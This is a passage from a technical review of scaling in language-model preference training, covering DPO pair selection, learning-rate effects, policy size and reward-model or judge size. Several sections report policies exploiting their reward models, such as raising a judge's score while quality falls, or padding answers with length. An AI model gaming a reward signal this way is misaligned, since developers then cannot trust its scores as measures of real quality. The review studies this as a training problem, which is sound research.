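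With more values, a smaller share of the pairs is relevant to each. The guaranteed growth rate of the margin is $\beta^2/(8K\tau)$, where $K$ is the number of values, so doubling $K$ doubles the training time needed to guarantee a given margin. If the dataset grows in proportion to $K$, a single pass is still long enough because it includes more steps.

The main theorem limits the error rate, the share of new pairs that the trained policy orders wrongly. With high probability,

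$$\text{error} \le 2KQ^2 e^{-Q^{1/4}/6}$$

If the number of prompts per value, $Q$, is fixed, the limit rises in proportion to the number of values, $K$. To keep the limit constant, $Q$ needs to grow only roughly as $(\log K)^4$, so the whole dataset must grow somewhat faster than $K$.

Developers can't use the formula to decide how many pairs to buy, because even with one value, the bound drops below 100% only when each cluster has more than five billion prompts. This simplified bound is useful only for its general direction, though Im and Li also derive a tighter one.

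To test the theory, Im and Li trained all the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 personality traits. As predicted, margins on both training and new statements grew more slowly with more traits. The model's internal representations of the traits also had a large part in common, and the parts that differed were nearly perpendicular. But the experiment varied the number of traits, not the number of statements per trait, so it supports the predicted slowdown but not the predicted benefit of more data. It also didn't meet the theorem's condition that $d \le 5Q$. Llama 2 represents each prompt with $d = 4{,}096$ numbers, so each cluster would need at least $Q = 820$ statements, but the dataset has 500.

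### Choosing a pair from many samples

A developer with a reward model can make DPO pairs without human labels, usually by sampling five responses per prompt from the policy and pairing the highest-scoring one with the lowest. Sampling more responses should give a better preferred response and a clearer contrast with the rejected one.

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that drawing more samples per prompt didn't help when they still made only one pair from them. They increased the number of samples from 5 to 200 for four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. AlpacaEval 2 scores fluctuated or declined, though one model improved slightly before declining.

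To find out why, they looked at the rewards of the 200 responses to each prompt, which were roughly normally distributed. For each prompt, they picked seven responses: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. They then built a dataset for each of the 21 possible pairings and trained all four models on each dataset.

The table shows length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rates when the preferred response was always the best of 200:

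| Reward of the rejected response | Llama 3 8B (SFT) | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Mistral 7B (SFT) | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 200 | 16.8% | 43.1% | 15.9% | 33.5% |
| 2 standard deviations below the mean | 19.1% | 48.1% | 19.6% | 34.2% |
| 1 below | 18.6% | 47.8% | 17.3% | 31.7% |
| Mean | 17.8% | 47.7% | 17.3% | 28.9% |
| 1 above | 17.6% | 38.1% | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| 2 above | 10.6% | 25.9% | 8.0% | 19.8% |

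A rejected response two standard deviations below the mean worked best for all four models. Using the worst response instead lowered performance by 0.7 to 5 points. Using a rejected response almost as good as the preferred one was much more harmful. The training loss hardly fell in that case, which suggests that the policy could not distinguish the two.

Pairing the best response with the worst gave the lowest training loss, but the policy did worse on new questions, so Xiao, Ye and colleagues suspect overfitting. Drawing more samples makes the rejected response less typical of what the policy writes. If rewards are normally distributed, the worst of 5 responses averages 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the worst of 200 averages 2.7 below. The worst of 200 is likely to be an unusual failure, such as a response that ignores the question. A policy can reduce its loss by making such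 failures even rarer, without learning much about what separates an excellent response from an ordinary one.

Their solution is to sample as many responses as the budget allows, then pair the best one, as the preferred response, with the worst of five chosen at random, as the rejected response. They describe the worst of five as a substitute for a response two standard deviations below the mean, though it is usually closer to one standard deviation below. With this rule, scores rose as the number of samples increased from 5 to 200, except for a slight drop at the end for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

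The gains were small for the amount of computing. These are the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct, with the first row taken from another team's published results:

| Pairing rule | Samples per prompt | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | 5 | 48.2% | 35.2% |
| Best against worst | 400 | 42.0% | 34.5% |
| Best against worst of five | 400 | 49.1% | 37.3% |

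Generating 80 times as many responses raised the scores by 0.9 and 2.1 points. Jinnai and Honda had obtained good results by pairing the best of 128 responses with the worst. They did not test a less extreme rejected response, which might have worked better.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

DPO policies can get worse with further training even though there is no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tests DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, by training models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize posts, with seven KL-penalty weights for each method. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

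As the policy moved further from the SFT model, its win rate rose and then fell. With weak KL penalties, the 6.9-billion-parameter policies often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and got worse over the rest. A stronger penalty could have made the remaining three-quarters of the pairs useful, even though a developer who compared the checkpoints might conclude that those pairs were harmful.

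Under the same penalty, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its starting point than the larger models did, and it began to decline almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to decline and showed little or none with IPO. The smallest model also relied more on simple features of the responses. Length alone explained much more of its implicit reward than it did for the larger models.

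The DPO loss allows this because it depends on the ratio between the two responses' probabilities and not on their total. Suppose an SFT model and two trained policies give these probabilities for one prompt:

| | Preferred response | Rejected response | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Policy A | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Policy B | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.978 |

Both policies make the preferred response ten times as likely as the rejected one, so they have the same loss. But Policy B has moved almost all its probability to responses that nobody compared, which could be good or terrible. Real datasets contain a tiny fraction of the possible responses to any prompt, so many such solutions exist. In a small simulated task, all three methods shifted probability to unseen responses and made both responses in the training pair less likely.

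In the summarization runs, win rates at first improved as the probability of preferred responses fell, and got worse only after it had fallen further, so a fall in that probability is not in itself a bad sign. Among policies of the same size, neither the training loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ordered correctly during training was clearly related to the win rate.

### When the learning rate is the real cause

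Developers who tune the learning rate for one dataset or model and reuse it for another may mistake the learning rate's effects for those of data or model size. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (October 2026) shows how large this error can be. The team trained five Qwen3 models with many combinations of learning rate and KL-penalty weight ($\beta$), each for one pass over the 259,000 pairs in Dolci-Instruct-DPO.

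DPO raised the 4-billion-parameter model's Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head comparisons, by 176 points over the SFT model. The best and worst settings were 295 points apart, and the worst left the policy rated below the SFT model. Changing the settings could therefore change the rating by more than DPO training did.

The best learning rate generally fell with model size, but it also depended on the test. The values below are in millionths:

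| Model size | All benchmarks | Chat benchmarks | Benchmarks with fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 1.7B | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 4B | 2 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 8B | 1 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 14B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4 |

Several of these values are at the edge of the range tested, so the best values may lie outside it. Across all benchmarks, the setting that worked best for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was the worst for the 4-billion-parameter model. A developer who tuned the smaller model and reused its settings for the larger one could easily conclude that larger models gain less from preference data.

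Reusing settings tuned on a smaller dataset can also make a larger one look worse than it is. The team repeated nine of the settings on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. For the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the best was a learning rate of $4 \times 10^{-6}$ with a $\beta$ of 0.04. That setting was the worst of the nine on Dolci-Instruct-DPO, which has more than four times as many pairs. The best setting there was a learning rate of $1 \times 10^{-6}$ with a $\beta$ of 0.01.

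The number of steps may partly explain this. With the optimizer used here, each step changes a parameter by an amount roughly proportional to the learning rate. One pass took 469 steps on UltraFeedback and 2,031 on Dolci-Instruct-DPO. For the two largest models, multiplying steps by the best learning rate gives 0.0019 and 0.0020, so these models may have done best when their parameters moved about the same total distance on both datasets. This is only a guess, because the datasets differ in content as well as size, $\beta$ also changed, and the two smallest models did best with the same learning rate on both.

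A fair comparison of dataset sizes would therefore tune the settings separately for each size. Djuhera and colleagues used the same settings for all their datasets, so part of UltraMix's advantage could come from settings that suited it. Separate tuning need not require full runs, because after about 30% of training on Dolci-Instruct-DPO, the ranking of settings had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ranking, depending on model size. Validation loss, the DPO loss on held-out pairs, was a poor substitute for benchmark scores. Choosing the setting with the lowest loss gave a policy about halfway between the best and the worst on average, and for the smallest model it picked the worst setting for chat.

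## Do larger policies gain more from the same feedback?

Larger policies usually finish preference training with higher scores, mainly because they start higher. The two studies that clearly measured each policy against its own starting point found that larger policies gained less. But in training with verifiable rewards, larger models have often gained more, and from fewer problems.

Whether a larger policy "benefits more" depends on the comparison. In this invented example, two policies train on the same prompts with the same reward model, and the numbers are benchmark scores:

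| Training prompts used | Small policy | Large policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (SFT model) | 40 | 60 |
| 500 | 41 | 62 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 63 |
| 5,000 | 46 | 63 |

The small policy gains 6 points over its SFT score and the large one gains only 3, although the large one still finishes 17 points ahead. The large policy needs half as many prompts as the small one to gain its first 2 points, so it is more sample-efficient, at least early on.

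Final scores reveal the least of these results about the value of feedback, though they are the easiest to report. Khatri and colleagues found that a model much larger than their 8-billion-parameter one reached a substantially higher ceiling. Their formula defines the possible gain as the ceiling minus the starting score, so the larger model had more to gain only if its starting score exceeded the smaller model's by less than its ceiling did. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) adds that a better benchmark score can come from a higher ceiling or from a faster approach to the same one.

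### Smaller gains for larger policies

Hou and colleagues trained policies of 9 to 200 billion parameters against a 32-billion-parameter reward model, using the same training strategy for all. The average gain across MATH, LiveCodeBench and GPQA (a set of difficult science questions) fell steadily with policy size, from 4.4 points to 1.9.

They describe this as inverse scaling, a term that usually means larger models do worse. Here the largest policy still improved, but the gain shrank with size. The drop is probably not just noise from the training setup, because their 9-billion-parameter policy gained between 4.1 and 4.8 points on the same three tests with this reward model, depending on the algorithm and the number of responses per prompt. However, all three tests measure reasoning. If RLHF mostly shapes style, readers might have noticed as much improvement in the largest policy as in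 the smallest.

Gao and colleagues had found a weaker effect in the same direction. They compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, using a proxy reward model with 12 million parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward but improved less before it peaked. The difference was clearest in best-of-N sampling, and the results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter proxy.

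The larger policy did not overoptimize more. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also similar in size. This surprised the team, who had thought a larger policy might exploit the reward model's errors sooner.

In their best-of-N formula, gold reward peaks at a distance of $\alpha/(2\beta)$, and the peak reward is that distance multiplied by $\alpha/2$. If two policies peak at the same distance but one gains 20% less there, then both its $\alpha$ and its $\beta$ must be 20% smaller, so it gains 20% less at every other distance too.

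The larger policy didn't learn faster either. Gao and colleagues found that after the same number of PPO steps, it had moved less far from its starting point than the smaller policy. They suggest that a larger policy may simply model the human demonstrations used in supervised fine-tuning better, which would raise its starting reward without helping it learn from feedback. The experiment compared only two policy sizes, so it can't show whether the trend continues. The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters, the same as the larger policy, so it may have failed to detect some of that policy's improvements.

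The ByteDance experiments measured only the extra gain from selecting better prompts and changing the order of tasks, not how much RLHF as a whole improved each policy over its SFT model. That extra gain was the same for both policy sizes on one test set and 0.2 points larger for the bigger policy on the other. Shen and colleagues call this a positive scaling trend, but a difference this small is very little evidence that larger policies benefit more. The results do suggest that the gain persists in a policy six times as large.

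### One policy size, two judges, different results

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) gives the most detailed recent comparison. It trained Qwen3 policies of 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on creative writing, where no automatic check can supply the reward, using an online version of DPO. At each step, the current policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts, a judge model picked the better story in each pair, and the policy trained on those choices.

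In the runs that compared policy sizes, the judge always had 4 billion parameters but came in two versions. The "Answer-Only" judge gave its verdict immediately. The "Thinking" judge wrote out its reasoning first, and was more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories. A separate 32-billion-parameter gold model, which had learned from Reddit votes, then compared stories from different policies to give each one an Elo rating. The table shows the highest gold ratings for three of the policy sizes, in runs of about 460 steps:

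| Policy | Answer-Only judge | Thinking judge | Peak with Thinking judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1,013 | 1,048 | Near the end |
| 4B | 1,488 | About 1,350 | Around step 320 |
| 8B | 1,736 | About 1,430 | Around step 130 |

The 8-billion-parameter policy reached the highest peak rating with both judges, but these ratings measure quality after training, not the gain from it. The study shows the ratings at step zero only as points on graphs, so it gives no figures for how much each policy improved.

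The peaks still show how large a head start would change the conclusion. With the Answer-Only judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked 248 Elo points above the 4-billion-parameter one, which corresponds to winning 81% of comparisons. If it would have won fewer than 81% before preference training, it gained more than the smaller policy. With the Thinking judge, the lead was only about 80 points, so the threshold is 61%. A model with twice the parameters could plausibly start out winning between 61% and 81% of comparisons. In that case, the larger policy gained more than the smaller one with the Answer-Only judge and less with the Thinking judge.

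With the Thinking judge, the largest policy peaked after about 25,000 prompts and got worse over the remaining 63,000 or so. The 4-billion-parameter policy also declined, and its ratings show clear overoptimization. Between steps 320 and 460, its rating from the Thinking judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. These ratings come from a separate set of comparisons with a different zero point. A developer who trained every policy for 460 steps and compared only the final versions would therefore underestimate what the larger policies could gain.

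The gold ratings may not be fully reliable. Like the Answer-Only judge, the gold model rates stories without reasoning and comes from the Qwen3 family, so it may share that judge's preferences. When the 4-billion-parameter policy was at its best under the Answer-Only judge, 94% of its stories had the same opening line. A different, much larger judge compared the best stories from the two kinds of training and preferred the Answer-Only ones in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to an even split to show which kind is better.

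### Faster learning with verifiable rewards

Verifiable rewards show how policy size affects learning when errors in a reward model play no part. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* describes training Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on the same mathematics problems, with three runs for each configuration. Two formulas fit the results closely:

$$\log L = -k(N)\log D + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1+N_0/N}$$

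Here $L$ is the share of held-out problems that the model gets wrong, $D$ is the number of training problems it has processed, and $N$ is the model's size. $E(N)$ sets the overall level of the curve. The slope $k(N)$ measures sample efficiency, since doubling the data multiplies the error rate by $2^{-k}$. The slope is steeper for larger models but can't exceed $K_{\max}$, and it reaches half that value at size $N_0$.

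One fit for the base models, which had no instruction training, gave $K_{\max} = 0.135$ and $N_0 = 11.5$ billion. The last three columns below follow from those values:

| Model | Final score (%) | Errors removed by doubling the data | Points gained in the last doubling | Increase in data needed to remove 10% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 18.2 | 1.9% | 1.6 | 43 times |
| 7B | 33.8 | 3.5% | 2.4 | 7.9 times |
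| 14B | 45.0 | 5.0% | 2.9 | 4.1 times |
| 32B | 54.0 | 6.7% | 3.3 | 2.9 times |
| 72B | 60.7 | 7.8% | 3.3 | 2.5 times |

Moving from 7 to 14 billion parameters nearly halves the data needed to reduce errors by 10%, while moving from 32 to 72 billion reduces that amount by only about 15%. The two largest models gained the same number of points from the last doubling of data, although the 72-billion-parameter model removed a larger share of its errors. This comparison assumes the fitted line held until the end of training. The same two formulas also fit Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters.

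A second analysis in the same study estimates how much each Qwen model could gain in total from this training: about 7 points for the 3-billion-parameter model, 19 for 7 billion, 25 for 14 billion, 33 for 32 billion and 31 for 72 billion. Every model needed between 3,600 and 5,900 problems to make half its gain, with no clear trend by size. By these estimates, larger models gained more from each problem because they had more to gain in total, not because they got halfway sooner. The estimates extrapolate from the first 30% of training, so the small drop at 72 billion may not be real.

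This is the opposite of what Hou and colleagues found, but the difficulty of the problems may explain part of the difference. A small model that fails most of the problems gets few groups with mixed results, so it learns little from GRPO. A small policy doesn't have this disadvantage with a reward model, which can nearly always rank its answers even when they are poor. Faster learning by larger models in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that they would also learn faster from preferences.

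Even with verifiable rewards, a larger model doesn't always gain more. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 1 and 4 billion parameters on the same 50 billion tokens, then trained them on mathematics problems with GRPO. The larger model scored higher on MATH before and after reinforcement learning, but its gain was no larger. Pretraining the smaller model on another 10 billion tokens, mostly mathematics and reasoning, substantially increased its gain.

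The 4-billion-parameter model had seen only 12.5 tokens per parameter, compared with 50 for the smaller one, so it may have been too lightly pretrained to use its extra capacity. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found that pretraining strongly affects later learning. The study pretrained small models on records of chess games, then used reinforcement learning to teach them chess puzzles. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised the success rate by a roughly constant amount, and that amount grew with the logarithm of pretraining tokens. Similarly, among language models pretrained on mathematical text, all with 1 billion parameters, those with more pretraining improved faster.

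Larger models in a released family have usually also learned more from pretraining, so comparing them measures the combined effect of parameter count and pretraining. A developer can't assume that extra parameters alone would produce the same result.

### How much room a policy has to improve

A simple explanation for smaller gains is that a larger policy makes fewer mistakes to begin with, so it has less headroom. One way to allow for this is to divide the gain by the distance between the starting score and 100%. The large policy from the opening example appears here with two possible starting scores:

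| Policy | SFT score | Trained score | Gain | Share of the remaining gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 | 46 | 6 | 10% |
| Large, starting at 60 | 60 | 63 | 3 | 7.5% |
| Large, starting at 80 | 80 | 83 | 3 | 15% |

A 3-point gain closes less of the gap than the small policy's 6-point gain in one case and more in the other. The result also depends on the highest achievable score. If 10% of the test questions have faulty answer keys, the real maximum is 90%, and the policy that starts at 80% has closed 30% of the gap.

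Hou and colleagues' results allow a rough test of whether headroom explains the larger policy's smaller gain. Their 9-billion-parameter SFT model averaged 32.3 on the three reasoning tests, so its gain of 4.4 points closed 6.5% of the gap to a perfect score. The 200-billion-parameter policy gained 1.9 points, which would close the same share only if it had started at about 71. They don't report its starting score, but 71 would have been exceptionally high on these tests in 2024. Headroom measured this way probably explains some but not all of the decline in gains.

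The ByteDance gains look slightly greater for the larger policy by this measure. Prompt selection and the new task order closed 1.8% of the gap for the smaller policy and 2.2% for the larger one on the first test set, and 1.6% and 2.1% on the second.

Under a KL penalty, however, gains depend on how much a policy's rewards vary, so distance from a perfect score is not always the right measure of room to improve. For right-or-wrong rewards, the variance on a prompt is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the policy's success rate, and it is largest at 50%. A policy that solves every problem half the time should therefore improve faster than one that solves every problem a third of the time, even though it has fewer mistakes left to correct.

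Two policies with the same average score of 50% can also differ in how much they can learn from reinforcement learning. A policy that solves every problem half the time has the maximum variance on each one. If a policy instead always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, it has no variance on any problem, so reinforcement learning can't improve it. If larger policies are more consistent, they could gain less long before their scores approach 100%. Hou and colleagues tested each policy only on its single most likely response to each question, which doesn't measure consistency.

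A similar argument applies to rewards with no upper limit, such as the gold reward that Gao and colleagues used. When gold rewards are normally distributed, the most a policy can gain at a given KL divergence is proportional to their standard deviation. If a larger policy's answers are more uniformly good, their rewards have a smaller standard deviation, so the policy can gain less at every KL divergence. That fits the flatter curve for the 6-billion-parameter policy, but so do the other explanations below.

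### A reward model too weak for the policy

Hou and colleagues suspect that inaccurate reward models add noise to policy training. A fixed reward model can become less useful for a better policy even if its errors don't grow. Suppose the gold rewards of a small policy's responses and the reward model's errors are both normally distributed with a variance of 1. Picking the response with the highest proxy reward then achieves 71% of the gain possible with a perfect reward model.

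Now suppose that a larger policy's gold rewards are half as spread out (a variance of 0.25), while the errors stay the same. The gain from best-of-N sampling would fall by half with a perfect reward model, but by 68% with the imperfect one, because errors would account for more of the differences between proxy rewards. Limited headroom can therefore remove a larger share of the gain when the reward model is weak.

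Hou and colleagues found that larger policies also gained less when the reward model had 200 billion parameters. This is some evidence against a weak reward model being the main cause, since giving it more parameters should help larger policies keep up. But it doesn't rule that explanation out, because more parameters alone may not make rewards more accurate on such difficult answers.

Gao and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the idea that larger policies overoptimize more. Their 6-billion-parameter policy was no more overoptimized than the smaller policy, even though it was 500 times larger than the smallest proxy reward model they paired it with. The DPO summarization runs showed the reverse pattern, since the 1-billion-parameter policy declined much sooner than the 6.9-billion-parameter one.

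The early peak under the Thinking judge is the best evidence that larger policies can exploit a reward model sooner. Raychev and colleagues suggest this explanation but note that their data don't prove it. Under the Answer-Only judge, which had the same number of parameters, the 8-billion-parameter policy was still close to its highest rating at step 450, so how a developer trains the judge can matter as much as its size. Signs of exploitation can also appear when the policy and reward model are the same size. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that a 7-billion-parameter policy raised its reward from a 7-billion-parameter reward model largely by writing longer answers.

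Replacing the reward model with a verifier would be a more direct test. Mathematics and programming made up much of Hou and colleagues' training data, so the same policies could train on those prompts with checked answers. If the largest policy then gained as much as the smallest, errors in the reward model would be the likely cause of its smaller gain before. The results with verifiable rewards suggest that the largest policy could gain as much, but Bansal and colleagues' comparison shows that accurate rewards don't guarantee it.

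### Settings tuned at one size

A larger policy may also gain less because its training settings don't suit it. Hou and colleagues did most of their experiments with the 9-billion-parameter model and used the same training strategy when they changed the policy's size. If the learning rate suited that model but was too high for the 200-billion-parameter one, the larger policy would have gained less than it could have.

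In other studies, the best settings changed with model size or training compute. Larger models generally needed lower learning rates in the Qwen3 experiments with ordinary DPO. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best learning rate and batch size change predictably with training compute. Shen and colleagues at ByteDance say that adjusting settings for larger policies needs more research and might increase those policies' gains.

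Using the same settings for every model size can also favour the larger policy. Raychev and colleagues used a learning rate of $1 \times 10^{-6}$ by default. In their ordinary DPO experiments, this was the best value across all benchmarks for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but the best values for the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models were four and eight times higher. The smaller policies may have learned too slowly, which would help explain why they peaked near the end of their runs with the Thinking judge. Those runs used a different training method from ordinary DPO, so the best learning rates may not transfer exactly. The mathematics experiments with Qwen2.5 also used one learning rate and one batch size for every model, so some of the apparent sample efficiency of larger models could come from settings that suited them.

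Training settings can't fully explain the larger policy's smaller gain, because Gao and colleagues saw it most clearly with best-of-N sampling, which has no learning rate or training steps. They also compared the policies at their peaks instead of after a fixed number of steps, which avoids penalizing a policy that learns more slowly or declines sooner. A comparison of trained policies would need to do the same, tune each size separately, and include every policy's starting score.

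## How large should the reward model be relative to the policy?

A larger reward model usually trains a better policy than a smaller one of the same kind, even when both are larger than the policy. But the reward model doesn't need to be any particular size relative to the policy. In one comparison, a 1.8-billion-parameter reward model improved a 32-billion-parameter policy more than a 72-billion-parameter reward model did. A different training method and reference answers helped the smaller reward model.

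### From small reward models to large ones

The InstructGPT team used one 6-billion-parameter reward model for every policy. It was more than four times the size of the smallest policy and about a twenty-ninth the size of the largest. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 175-billion-parameter reward models might have predicted labels better, but the team decided against them because their training was less stable, which made them poor starting points for PPO's value function, and because they would have needed far more compute. In preliminary experiments, the smaller reward models led to equally strong policies.

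*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, still describes the reward model as usually much smaller than the policy. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports growing support for reward models at least as large as the policy, because these larger models generally judge responses better, though they often overfit. It cites Llama 2, whose developers built the reward model from a version of the chat model so that both would have the same knowledge. A reward model with less knowledge than the policy may miss the policy's factual errors.

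Some recent recipes use reward models much larger than the policy. *Nemotron-Cascade* trained policies of 8 and 14 billion parameters with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them used for each token. Its judge had 235 billion parameters and used 22 billion per token, making it seven to eight times the policy's size by either count. These recipes show that large reward models can work, but not that smaller ones would have failed. Showing that would take experiments in which only the reward model changes.

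### Reasoning, chat and style

Hou and colleagues trained reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters on the same data and used each to train copies of a 9-billion-parameter SFT model. The table shows how many points the policy gained or lost when the larger reward model replaced the smaller one:

| Test | PPO, 4 responses per prompt | GRPO, 4 responses | PPO, 16 responses | GRPO, 16 responses |
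|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | +2.1 | +1.3 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| GPQA | +2.5 | +1.2 | +1.5 | +2.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | +0.3 | +3.3 | +0.7 | +1.7 |
| GSM8K | +1.5 | +0.8 | +1.7 | +0.9 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | −0.6 | +1.7 | −1.7 | −0.8 |

The larger reward model did better in all 16 reasoning comparisons. Many of the differences are individually small enough to be noise, but noise alone would rarely produce differences in the same direction every time. Averaged over all five tests, the larger reward model with four responses per prompt did slightly better than the smaller one with sixteen.

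On AlignBench, the Chinese-language chat test, the smaller reward model had a clear advantage. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger one overfitted noise in human preferences. The training data fit this explanation, because only the chat data used preference pairs, while the mathematics and programming labels recorded whether each answer was correct. The reasoning results therefore show that the larger reward model recognised correct answers better, but not that it learned human preferences better.

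The *Nemotron-Cascade* experiments gave the opposite result for chat. The team trained reward models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, built from Qwen2.5 models, and used each to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. The largest reward model produced the highest score on the version of Arena Hard that corrects for style, such as length and formatting. The 7-billion-parameter reward model looked much better without that correction, because it had mainly taught the policy to write longer answers. Response lengths stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter reward model.

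The policy trained with the largest reward model also scored about 3 points higher on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition test, than the policy trained with the smallest. Programming scores differed by less than 1 point. The team had removed mathematics and competitive-programming prompts from this stage, so the improvement in mathematics was a side effect of preference training.

Cleaner labels might explain why a larger reward model helped with chat here but not in the experiments of Hou and colleagues. The largest source of human-labelled pairs in the Nemotron data records how strongly annotators preferred one response, and the team dropped pairs that annotators had rated about equal. Removing those pairs would leave a large reward model with less noise to overfit. This is only a guess, because the two studies also used different policies, tests and languages.

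Training with the 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to collapse, and the Nemotron team tried two ways to prevent this. One was to average the loss within each response before averaging across responses, so that long responses no longer counted for more than short ones. The other was reward shaping, which squeezes the normalized rewards in each group into the range from −1 to 1 so that extreme scores have less influence. The table shows the best checkpoint before collapse:

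| Training with the 7B reward model | Step | Arena Hard | Arena Hard, corrected for style | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty only | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| Same, with equal weight for each response | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 53.2 |
| Same, with reward shaping | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 51.2 |

Reward shaping allowed another 400 steps of training and raised the ordinary Arena Hard score by 2.1 points. But the style-corrected score fell by 0.8 and the mathematics score by 2.0, so the extra steps may have improved little besides style. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model and a different policy of 8 billion parameters, the team removed all three safeguards, including the KL penalty, and chat scores rose slightly.

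Training with a very large judge can still require safeguards. Yang and colleagues used a judge with 235 billion parameters, but they still applied a KL penalty and adjusted the rewards to favour shorter responses when quality was similar.

### Judges from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters

Raychev and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on creative writing, using judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

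The 32-billion-parameter gold model was trained on 21,000 pairs of human-written stories and matched 79% of the Reddit votes on other pairs. It then labelled about 22,000 more pairs, which were used to train all the judges. The Answer-Only judges were trained by supervised fine-tuning to give the gold model's verdict directly. The Thinking judges were trained with GRPO, which rewarded them for reaching that verdict after writing out their reasoning. During policy training, each judge compared every pair of new stories in both orders, and the system discarded pairs whose two verdicts cancelled out.

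The table gives the policy's Elo ratings from the gold model, for judges at least as large as the policy. The averages cover the five best snapshots from each run:

| Judge size | Answer-Only, average | Answer-Only, peak | Thinking, average | Thinking, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 1,467 | 1,488 | About 1,330 | About 1,350 |
| 8B | 1,513 | 1,549 | 1,488 | 1,507 |
| 14B | 1,630 | 1,719 | 1,437 | 1,451 |

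With Answer-Only judges, the best policy trained with the 14-billion-parameter judge had an expected win rate of 79% against the best policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge. Going from 4 to 8 billion parameters helped much less, with an expected win rate of 59% over the same 4-billion-parameter baseline. Every run started from the same policy, so differences in the starting policy can't explain these results.

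The 8-billion-parameter Thinking judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one. This is weak evidence that larger Thinking judges stop helping, because each size had only one run and ratings fluctuate. In another run, a policy's rating rose by 128 points in ten steps, more than twice the difference between the two judges' peak ratings.

Raychev and colleagues summarized the effects of size by fitting

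$$Y = b_0 + b_P\log_2 P + b_R\log_2 R$$

separately for each type of judge, where $Y$ is the average rating of the five best snapshots, $P$ is the policy's size and $R$ is the judge's size. The slopes $b_P$ and $b_R$ give the extra Elo points for each doubling:

| | Answer-Only judges | Thinking judges |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling the judge's size | 136 | 116 |
| Doubling the policy's size | 176 | 119 |

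An extra 136 points corresponds to winning 69% of comparisons. The first row measures only the effect of the judge, while the second includes any advantage that larger policies already had.

The fits explain 95% of the variation in ratings, but they use six coefficients to describe 16 runs, and their typical error is about 51 points. They also overstate the observed gain from judges larger than the policy. As Answer-Only judges grew from 4 to 14 billion parameters, the average rating rose by 163 points, or about 90 per doubling. Increasing the judge's size probably helped more when it was smaller than the policy than when it was larger.

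The KL penalty had an even larger effect than judge size. In separate runs with an Answer-Only judge, reducing the penalty weight from 0.1 to 0.002 (the study's default was 0.02) raised the policy's peak gold rating from about 378 to 1,122. The study did not tune the penalty for each judge size, so it may understate the value of larger judges if they work well with a weaker penalty.

### Would another judge agree?

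Answer-Only judges produced a higher peak than Thinking judges in seven of eight matched comparisons, by an average of 126 points across all eight. Their policies also lost less of the gain by the end of the run, falling 60 points from the peak on average instead of 130. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the gap between the two types did not grow steadily with judge size:

| Judge size | Answer-Only peak minus Thinking peak | 95% interval |
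|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |

The intervals reflect uncertainty about the comparisons between stories, but they don't include the variation that would come from training the policies again.

The much larger judge was a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which Raychev and colleagues used to check two of these results on 40 prompts each. The Answer-Only policy's stories won 17 of 40 comparisons with the 4-billion-parameter judges and 25 of 40 with the 14-billion-parameter ones. Its overall win rate was 42 of 80, with a 95% interval of 42 to 63%.

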